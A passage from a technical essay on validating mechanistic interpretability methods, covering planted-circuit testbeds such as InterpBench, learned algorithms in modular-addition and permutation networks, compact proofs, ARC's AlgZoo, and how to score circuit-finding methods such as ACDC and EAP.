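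But compression can change the steps of the computation, as it seems to have done in the sorting network, and then the program's annotations no longer describe the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues could have trained more of the weights to make the result more realistic, but this would have allowed even more departure from the program. Compression also leaves the idle components in place, as InterpBench points out.

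### Training a network towards a known algorithm

Another approach trains an ordinary network from scratch to carry out the algorithm's intermediate steps as well as produce its answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, called *interchange intervention training*. It is based on the idea that a network has a certain causal structure if it responds to interventions as that structure predicts, so the designer can train the network to respond that way.

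She first decides which components should represent which variables of the algorithm. During training, she makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and penalizes any difference between their outputs. Let $I(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on base input $b$ when part $V$ has the value it takes on source input $s$. If $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network and $\Pi(V)$ the set of components that should represent the variable $V$, the interchange loss is

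$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(I(A, b, s, V),\; I(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big).$$

Interchange intervention training turns interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from a test into a training objective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the technique for patients with type 1 diabetes, states that if the loss falls to zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction (a faithful simplification) of the network. The paper also notes that the result can depend on which components the designer chooses.

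The guarantee is incomplete because this training never intervenes on the components that have no role in the algorithm. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network with three nodes that should compute $3x + 2$ using only node A. Suppose that A merely passes on $x$, node B reads A's output and doubles it, and node C always outputs 2. The network adds up all three outputs, which gives $3x + 2$.

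| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Input 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Input 1, with A from input 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Input 1, with B from input 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Input 1, with C from input 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Input 1, with C set to zero | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Interchange training swaps only A. The output is then 14, as the algorithm predicts, so the loss is zero. But B does much of the multiplication, and anyone who used this network to test explanation methods would mark down a method that correctly identified B's role.

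The same gap could result in the wrong algorithm in a network for the fraction task. Suppose the designer wants the network to average, and assigns one MLP to the marker and one head to the average. The network might instead use that head to count, and use a later MLP, to which she assigned nothing, to divide the count by the position. Both algorithms give the same answers when she swaps the marker, or swaps the head's output but keeps it at the same position. With only these swaps, the interchange loss could be zero in a network that counts.

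To close the gap, Gupta and colleagues add a *strictness loss*. If $U$ is a component with no role in the algorithm and $y_b$ is the right answer for the base input, this loss is

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; I(N, b, s, U)\big).$$

Swapping a component outside the circuit should leave the answer unchanged. The penalty would apply to node B, because swapping it turns 5 into 11, and to the MLP that divides the count by the position. It would not apply to node C, which has the same value on every input. Components outside the circuit may therefore still contribute a constant.

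The full procedure, *strict interchange intervention training*, also includes the usual loss for wrong answers without interventions. For each pair of inputs, the original version updates the weights once for each of the three losses. It swaps the components outside the circuit one at a time, so the network can still contain backups. Gupta and colleagues later swapped these components jointly, including each one with a 50% chance. They also combined the three losses into a single update, which made training more stable.

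### The InterpBench networks and their circuits

InterpBench contains 86 networks that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Eighty-five of them are based on programs compiled with Tracr, and 59 of those programs came from *TracrBench*. The remaining network implements a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect object identification (IOI). The tasks include removing repeated tokens, classifying words by how often they occur, and the fraction task.

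Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the algorithms in Tracr networks. The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr networks usually have one or two, so some heads are spare and should stay out of the circuit. Gupta and colleagues chose at random which heads would be in the circuit. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor.

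They evaluated 16 of these networks in detail, along with the IOI network. They trained the 16 until each scored 100% on two measures, using separate validation data: IIA for the components in the circuit, and the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. The 69 networks they added later often fall slightly short of 100%. For instance, one that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.6% on the second measure.

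To check the circuits, Gupta and colleagues intervened on each node and recorded how often the answer changed. For tasks with a numerical answer, they counted a change of 0.05 or more. These are the ranges across nodes for three of the networks:

| Task | Intervention | Nodes in the circuit | Nodes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even word length | Swap with another input | 100% | 0% |
| | Replace with the average | 56% | 0% |
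| | Set to zero | 30% | 0% |
| Fraction of x's | Swap with another input | 100% | 0–9% |
| | Replace with the average | 71–80% | 0–9% |
| | Set to zero | 72–97% | 0–43% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | Swap with another input | 71–99% | 0% |
| | Replace with the average | 61–76% | 0% |
| | Set to zero | 82–98% | 0–100% |

Swaps separate the two groups of nodes well in all three networks. The separation is less clean in the fraction network, where swapping one node outside the circuit changed 9% of the answers, despite the perfect score during validation. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the strictness loss, nodes outside the circuit often had large effects, so this loss is necessary.

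Zero ablation gives different results. For half of the nodes outside the bracket network's circuit, setting the node to zero changed the answer at least 75% of the time. The last row of the $3x + 2$ table shows how this can happen. C contributes a constant, so swapping it does nothing, but setting it to zero changes the output from 5 to 3. Many of the outside nodes with large effects varied very little between inputs, which fits this explanation, but Gupta and colleagues could not explain all of them. They accept that the result may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

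Another of their results seems more worrying. They replaced *all* the nodes outside the circuit with their averages at once, which amounts to running the known circuit by itself. None of the fraction network's answers stayed within 0.05 of the right one, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, a generous tolerance for a fraction between 0 and 1. Accuracy was 53% on the bracket task and ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 tasks that require choosing a category.

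Gupta and colleagues attribute the drops to the strict tolerance for numerical answers and to the unusual activations that such a large intervention creates. But if the nodes outside the circuit were constant, replacing them with their averages at each position would change nothing. Some of these nodes probably do vary, in ways that have a large combined effect even though each matters little alone. The original strictness loss couldn't prevent this because training swapped only one node at a time. In these networks, even the correct circuit can score poorly on the usual measures of faithfulness.

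The answer key also describes attention heads only as wholes, because training constrained each head but not its parts, such as the part that determines which positions the head attends to and the part that determines what it copies from them. The key can be used to check whether a method identifies the right head, but not whether it correctly explains what happens inside that head.

### Comparison with normally trained networks

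Researchers accept these uncertainties to get more realistic networks. Gupta and colleagues tested this realism by training ordinary networks on the same tasks and comparing them with the others in two ways. For the fraction task, they used KL divergence to measure how much the networks' weight distributions differed. They also ran ACDC, the automatic circuit-finding method, with a range of thresholds, replaced the nodes it rejected with their averages, and recorded the resulting accuracy. The correlation between the accuracies of two kinds of network, averaged over five tasks, measures how similarly they responded as the threshold changed.

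| Compared with normally trained networks | Difference in weights (lower is closer) | Correlation under ACDC (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Strict interchange training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Interchange training without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both kinds of interchange training produce networks much closer to normally trained ones than compiling does. The version without the strictness loss comes slightly closer, though Gupta and colleagues think the difference is too small to support strong claims. The strictness loss could plausibly make networks a little less natural, because it prevents them from spreading the computation over spare components.

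This evidence for realism is fairly weak. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy the algorithm but leave the distribution of weights unchanged. The ACDC comparison is more informative about how the networks behave under a method, but it covers only one method and a handful of tasks. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage in their benchmark comparison.

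Circuits in real language models are also less sharply separated from the rest of the network. Gupta and colleagues ran the same swap test on GPT-2 small with the published IOI circuit. Swapping a node in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared to 0.9% for a node outside it, and some nodes outside had larger effects than some inside. They left out the first MLP, which has an effect of 99.9% but no clear place in the published circuit. The small effects suggest that the model has backups or spreads the work over many components, which the strictness loss discourages.

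The InterpBench networks are also very small, and each performs a single task. They have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The networks based on Tracr still have no layer normalisation, because they copy the architecture of compiled networks.

### Choosing a route and checking the result

| Route | What the builder knows | Main costs |
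|---|---|---|
| Design only the data | The task and the planted clues, but not which clues the network uses | None beyond ordinary training, but the result can't serve as an answer key |
| Set the weights by hand | Every step | New design work for each task |
| Compile a program | Every step and where it happens | Somebody has to write the program, and the weights look unlike trained ones |
| Compile, then compress | The original program, which the compressed network may not follow exactly | One to four hours on two processor cores, and a comparison of every layer |
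| Interchange training | The chosen components respond to swaps as the algorithm predicts | Other components may do part of the work |
| Strict interchange training | In addition, swapping any one other component leaves the answer unchanged | One to eight hours on a graphics processor, and training may fail |

What the last two rows promise holds only as far as training succeeded, and only for inputs like those the builder tested.

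A compiled network is a sensible first choice for finding mistakes in a new method, because its algorithm is known for certain and a wrong answer can't be blamed on doubt about the correct one. Strict interchange training is better for comparing methods that people intend to use on trained networks, but it requires more checking. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to extend InterpBench because they needed more examples with known answers to train a network to predict circuits. They applied the strict training procedure to 30 more candidates from TracrBench and kept only 8.

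Before relying on a testbed, its builder should run six checks:

1. *Reload the saved network and run it on new inputs.* This simple test eliminated 21 of the 30 candidates, which failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. Another program didn't compile within the time limit. Tan and colleagues also found that one of the networks released with InterpBench was defective.
2. *Swap every component in the circuit, using new pairs of inputs.* The reload test only establishes that the answers are right. The swaps should include some for which rival algorithms predict different answers, such as swaps between positions.
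3. *Swap the components outside the circuit, both one at a time and in groups.* Single swaps can miss backups and small effects that add up.
4. *Repeat the test with other kinds of ablation.* If the results differ, the answer key should specify the ablation for which it holds. Otherwise a method that uses zero ablation may lose marks for correctly finding a component that supplies a constant.
5. *Train an ordinary network of the same size on the same task.* If a method behaves very differently on the two networks, its score on the testbed may depend on how the builder made them.
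6. *Count how many different answers the testbed contains.* Tan and colleagues considered 84 InterpBench networks and removed 48 because their circuits were the same as those of 8 others.

The duplicates probably arise because many of the programs apply one function to each number separately, such as squaring it or taking its sine. Tracr turns any such function into a lookup table in an MLP, so only the table differs between their circuits. These networks can still test whether a method identifies *what* a component computes. For a method that only locates *where* the computation happens, the right answer is the same for all of them, so counting each one as a separate success would greatly overstate its record.

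## What can be checked when the network learned its own algorithm

People design planted algorithms. To study the algorithms that training produces, researchers train small networks in the ordinary way on tasks such as addition, then work out what the networks learned. They know the correct output for every input, so they can often measure a network's accuracy exactly by testing all the inputs. But they have no known algorithm to compare with the one they think the network learned.

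### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and the network eventually got almost all the others right too. They concluded that it adds by rotating around a circle:

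1. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two inputs using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

The network does this for five values of $w$ at once and adds up the scores, so the right answer stands out more clearly.

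Nanda and colleagues found periodic patterns throughout the network, but any algorithm that places numbers on a circle could produce those. Other evidence was more specific. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the real scores with this sum lowered the network's loss on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

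This is strong evidence about one kind of network, but it doesn't carry over to all similar ones. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. The standard one used the algorithm above, which they call the *clock*. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, and a transformer can use attention for this. The other network was identical except that its attention was constant, so it couldn't multiply this way, and it learned a different algorithm, the *pizza*.

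The pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU units can easily compute those. For one circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

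The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock, all these pairs add up to 2:

| Inputs | 1, 1 | 8, 6 | 11, 3 | 10, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Score of the right answer (clock) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the right answer (pizza) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 1 and 7, which have a different sum, so a single pizza can't distinguish the two pairs.

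The two algorithms should therefore fail in different ways. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles, which fail at different values of this difference, accuracy was 91.4%. The standard transformer made no errors with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

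The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores on each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, while the clock formula accounted for about 75%. Someone who hadn't considered the pizza formula might have accepted 75% as a good but noisy fit. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that follow neither algorithm, and sharp switches between the two algorithms as they varied the network's width and attention strength.

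### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

The numbers modulo 113 form a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every element can be undone. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Given two shuffles, the network has to output the single shuffle with the same effect. Two research teams trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on this task and came to different conclusions about how the networks work.

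In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a general version of the clock. Every shuffle corresponds to a matrix, and multiplying the matrices combines the shuffles. A network that has the matrices for shuffles $a$ and $b$ can multiply them, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer $c$, and add up the diagonal of the final matrix. In the simplest version, this sum is the number of cards that end up where they started, which is five only if $c$ is the right answer. According to this *representation* explanation, the network uses smaller matrices, called irreducible representations, that behave in the same way.

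The explanation accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the output scores of four networks that add modulo 113, but only 59% in one of the $S_5$ networks, an early sign that the explanation was incomplete.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no matrices in the weights, apart from a trivial case with a single number. Instead, most neurons seemed to check where a particular card goes. One might test whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1, by adding a number for each shuffle:

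| Place *j* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place *j* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the second shuffle moves the card from place *j* to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when *j* is the same in both rows, which means the card goes from place 5 to place 1. All the shuffles that move it there form a *coset*. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of places, identify the shuffle.

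A single neuron does this imperfectly, because ReLU turns negative sums into 0 and makes them look like a match. The network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to catch these cases. The coset explanation therefore predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron could then replace two. Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, and the average loss fell. They also correctly predicted that reversing the signs for one shuffle would ruin the network (accuracy fell to 0%), while reversing both would change nothing.

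They presented the absolute-value result as evidence against the representation explanation. But that explanation never specified how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices, so it predicts neither this result nor the opposite when someone replaces them. Settling the dispute required a test that penalises an explanation for what it leaves out.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a test. The researcher uses her explanation to write a program that reads the network's weights and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. The test measures the quality of the explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one and how much computation the proof takes.

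Both numbers are necessary because there are two ways to get a valid proof without understanding the network. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation, and guaranteeing an accuracy of "at least 0%" takes none. A good explanation gives a high guarantee with little computation.

To make the guarantee hold, Gross and colleagues use *pessimal ablation*, which replaces the parts of a network that the explanation doesn't cover with whatever values would hurt its performance most. If the explained parts put the right answer ahead by 5 points, and the rest can't shift the scores by more than 3, the network must be right on that input. If the rest could shift them by 6, the input doesn't count towards the guarantee, even if the actual shift is only 0.1.

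Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks each had one attention head and no MLPs, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4.

They wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different extents. These are some of the average results:

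| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately ("cubic") | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the way attention grows with the number ("sub-cubic") | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. It relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. Proofs that take even less computation use more of the explanation, but their guarantees are much weaker.

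The last row shows how adding separate worst cases can give an unrealistic total. Suppose one part of the network contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 from the first, where $y = 0$, and −10 from the second, where $y = 10$. The resulting total of −10 would require $y$ to have two values at once. The better sub-cubic proof largely avoids this by moving the contribution that depends on $y$ into one place before taking the worst cases.

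This works only when the researcher knows how the errors are related. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, the matrix that determines attention is a product of several others. Simplifying the product directly causes little error, but simplifying each factor and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way gives a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues call this *structureless* error, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, even a correct explanation of a deep network could give a useless bound. *Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, but says that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

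There is some evidence that the bounds depend on how accurate the explanation is, as well as on how much computation the proof takes. Some proofs assume that attention depends on a single direction, the size of the number. Among the 151 networks, those that fit this assumption more closely tended to get better bounds from the same type of proof.

### What the proofs showed about the shuffling networks

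Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. They also tested a third explanation, based on their observation that each group of neurons uses a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and that the matrices in the representation explanation only permute these vectors. They call such a set a *ρ-set*, after the usual symbol for a representation.

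The ρ-set explanation implies that the network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, so an idealised version that is right on one pair is right on all 14,400. The proof takes three steps:

1. Build the idealised network and run it once, to see how far the right answer is ahead of the others.
2. Calculate from the weights how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
3. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

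With the coset explanation, this kind of proof gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from the representation explanation either, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box. With the ρ-set explanation, the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. That proof took 0.75 seconds to check on average, compared to 2.2 seconds for trying every pair.

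The prediction that separated the explanations was therefore a lower bound on the whole network's accuracy, which must hold if the explanation is correct. Both earlier teams had made correct observations about single neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that one neuron's response to one of the shuffles has the ρ-set form exactly when it has both of the properties that the other teams reported. The earlier explanations lacked a precise account of how the neurons work together.

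The ρ-set explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common one takes 25 neurons and the rare one 100. The explanation fits the pattern well, but the pattern was already known, so this is weaker evidence than a new prediction would have been.

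A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation because, as Wu and colleagues point out, somebody has to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and their translation may have been too pessimistic. Poor bounds still helped them find gaps in their own explanation. Many of the networks with these bounds turned out not to match it. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In the 55% of networks without such a mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

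Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation can't be true, and the results went in the same direction. So passing these interventions was weak evidence for the explanation, though failing them would have been strong evidence against it. With compact proofs, success is the stronger evidence, because if the explanation is wrong, it is hard to get a high guarantee from a proof that takes little compute. A low guarantee may only mean that the proof was poorly constructed. It therefore makes sense to use both interventions and compact proofs.

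### AlgZoo and the cost of full understanding

Assuming the worst about every unexplained part may be too strict. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has since concentrated on estimates that need to be accurate but come with no guarantee. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases for this approach. It contains small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of algorithmic task. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

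ARC requires an explanation to give a *mechanistic estimate*, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from the weights instead of measured on sample inputs. ARC's practical test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its stricter test is *surprise accounting*, which counts how much coincidence the explanation leaves unexplained.

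A check that had a one in two chance of coming out as it did adds 1 bit of surprise, and a check with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The total includes every check in the explanation, plus any surprise about the network's accuracy that the explanation leaves. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. A long list of unexplained facts about the weights would fail this test, even if it predicted the accuracy perfectly.

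The clearest example is a network with 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and has to say which is the second largest, which here means the smaller one. ARC worked out how to build a perfect version by hand. It keeps two values, $p$ and $q$, which both start at 0. After reading a number $x$, it updates them to

$$p' = \mathrm{ReLU}(-p + q + x), \qquad q' = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q - x).$$

At the end, the first position gets the score $p - q$ and the second gets $q - p$.

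| Input | 3, then 5 | 5, then 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q* after the first number | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| *p*, *q* after the second number | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Scores of the two positions | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| Answer | First | Second |

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights don't balance perfectly. The difference between its two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions, the imbalance between $a_0$ and $a_1$ causes no errors. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. From this, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

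The explanation required these checks:

- the signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 weights is larger or smaller than 1 (14 bits)
- which coefficient is larger in each of the four harmless regions (4 bits)
- the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions (about 22 bits)

The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training used about that many bits, since it probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC didn't measure this, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on a judgement.

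The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking every one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

ARC has not yet fully explained a 432-parameter network that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, and has invited others to try. Five of the network's 16 neurons compute recognisable quantities, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one number left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one, and ARC can't deduce the trained network's accuracy.

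One reader who took up the challenge found that a simple formula closely fits the activations of four neurons, using the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another described how the network's internal state moves along a spiral that encodes positions, with a small correction that depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. When asked to turn this into an estimate deduced from the weights, the second reader wrote out the network's steps as a series of linear operations, but wasn't sure that this met the requirements. ARC is asking for much more than these findings, which many researchers would probably accept as a good explanation of the network.

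### Learned and planted algorithms as tests

Networks that learned their own algorithm address Lindsay's worry about testing methods only on mechanisms that people expect, because few people would have thought of planting the pizza algorithm or a ρ-set. Compact proofs also provide evidence that doesn't depend on trusting whoever built the network, because anyone can check the guarantee against the weights.

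But without a planted answer, we can't tell how often a test gives the wrong verdict. When the coset explanation got 0%, the fault could have been in the explanation or in the proof. We could check by building a network that does use cosets and seeing whether the same type of proof gives a good bound. If it still gave 0%, we could learn very little about the coset explanation from the earlier result.

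Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, so an algorithm found in one network may not be the right answer for another. For example, a researcher who assumed that every network trained on modular addition uses the clock algorithm would give a low score to a method that correctly found the pizza algorithm. Before using such a network to score a method, a researcher should at least run on it the tests that distinguish the known algorithms.

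## How to score a method against the known answer

To score a circuit-finding method, a researcher runs it on networks with planted circuits and measures how well its answers match them. She can score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the same way if she has planted features in the activations it has to explain. The procedure has five steps:

1. *Fix the unit.* The answer key and the method's output must both consist of nodes, of edges or of features.
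2. *Run the method over its whole range of thresholds.* Most methods have a setting that controls how much they keep. At a single setting, one method may win only because the setting happened to suit it.
3. *Compare every result with the key*, and combine the comparisons into one score per network.
4. *Repeat this on many networks with different circuits.* Each network counts as one data point, because a method's mistakes on edges of the same network often have a common cause.
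5. *Test the differences between methods statistically*, network by network, since some circuits are harder to find than others whatever the method.

### The area under the ROC curve

Most circuit-finding methods give each edge a score and keep the edges that score above a threshold as the circuit. An edge is true if it belongs to the planted circuit and false otherwise. The *true positive rate* is the share of true edges that the method keeps, and the *false positive rate* is the share of false edges it keeps.

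Suppose a network has eight edges. The three true ones score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five false ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. As we lower the threshold, the rates change like this:

| Keep edges that score at least | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 1 |

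Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The area under it, or *AUROC*, is

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 1 = 0.80.$$

If every true edge is paired with every false edge, the AUROC also equals the share of pairs in which the true edge has the higher score. Here the true edge with a score of 0.9 ranks above all five false edges, the one with 0.6 ranks above four, and the one with 0.3 ranks above three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.80. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

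The result depends on how many thresholds the researcher tries. If she looked only at circuits of two, four and eight edges and joined the points with straight lines, the same scores would give an area of 0.63.

A method can also have a high AUROC and still produce a useless circuit, because true edges are usually rare. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 edges are true, and a method ranks 15 false edges first and the 15 true ones next. Each true edge ranks above 232 of the 247 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. But none of the 15 highest-scoring edges is true. It therefore helps to report *precision* (the share of kept edges that are true) and *recall* (another name for the true positive rate) for circuits about as large as the planted one.

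### Five methods on InterpBench

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their InterpBench networks, which they had trained to follow known programs:

- *ACDC* tries removing each edge in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.
- *Node subnetwork probing* gives each node an adjustable mask. Gradient descent then looks for masks that preserve the behaviour with as few nodes as possible.
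- *Edge subnetwork probing* does the same with a mask for each edge.
- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of giving an edge its value from another input, and scores all edges at once.
- *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) averages the gradients at several points along the way from one input to the other, in this case ten.

They calculated the AUROC for edges and compared the methods in pairs. For ACDC, the results were:

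| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.03 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.555 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's on another randomly chosen network, so 0.5 means no difference.

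ACDC therefore clearly beat node subnetwork probing and plain EAP. But on the network that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP did better than ACDC. An earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues relied largely on circuits that researchers had found by hand, and it rated ACDC and subnetwork probing about equal.

ACDC's lead over edge subnetwork probing is less certain. Gupta and colleagues name a test that treats the two sets of AUROCs as unrelated, but with 16 networks, such a test couldn't give a p-value of 0.03 for an effect size of 0.541. The values fit a *signed-rank* test much better. This test ranks the differences between the two methods on each network by size, then calculates how often random plus and minus signs would favour one method at least as strongly. It suits this comparison because it can detect a small but consistent lead. However,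 five methods make ten pairs, and testing more pairs makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. A standard correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by ten, and the p-value of 0.03 is above the resulting 0.005.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, because the difference wasn't significant. That goes too far, since 16 networks may be too few to detect a modest difference.

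Even the clear win over node subnetwork probing may be partly due to scoring on edges. In that comparison, an edge counted as found if node subnetwork probing kept both of its nodes. Suppose it keeps exactly the right nodes in the fraction network: the input, the MLP that writes the marker, the head that averages it, and the output. These four nodes have six edges between them, because the residual stream connects each node to every later one. With resample ablation, only three of the six are in the circuit, so the method would get three false edges even with the right nodes.

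### Why small gradients may have mattered

Of the five methods, only ACDC tests edges by intervening on them. The others use gradients, which were very small in these networks. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the small gradients are why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse.

For example, suppose the right answer's score is 10 points above the wrong one's, which gives it a probability of 0.99995. Swapping one edge puts it 10 points below, and the probability falls to almost 0. The probability curve is nearly flat at the starting point, so extrapolating from its slope there predicts a fall of only 0.0009. Averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced points along the way, as EAP-IG does, predicts a fall of 0.998.

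A network trained until it makes no mistakes is on this flat part of the curve for almost every input. Language models often spread probability over several possible next words, so plain EAP might do better on them. If so, the low score comes from how the testbed was trained rather than from a general weakness of the method.

Nobody tested this explanation in the comparison, and small gradients alone wouldn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the edges' scores. Dividing every score by a thousand, for example, leaves that order unchanged. The gradients would also have to be noisy, or shrink more for some edges than for others.

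### A predictor trained on planted circuits

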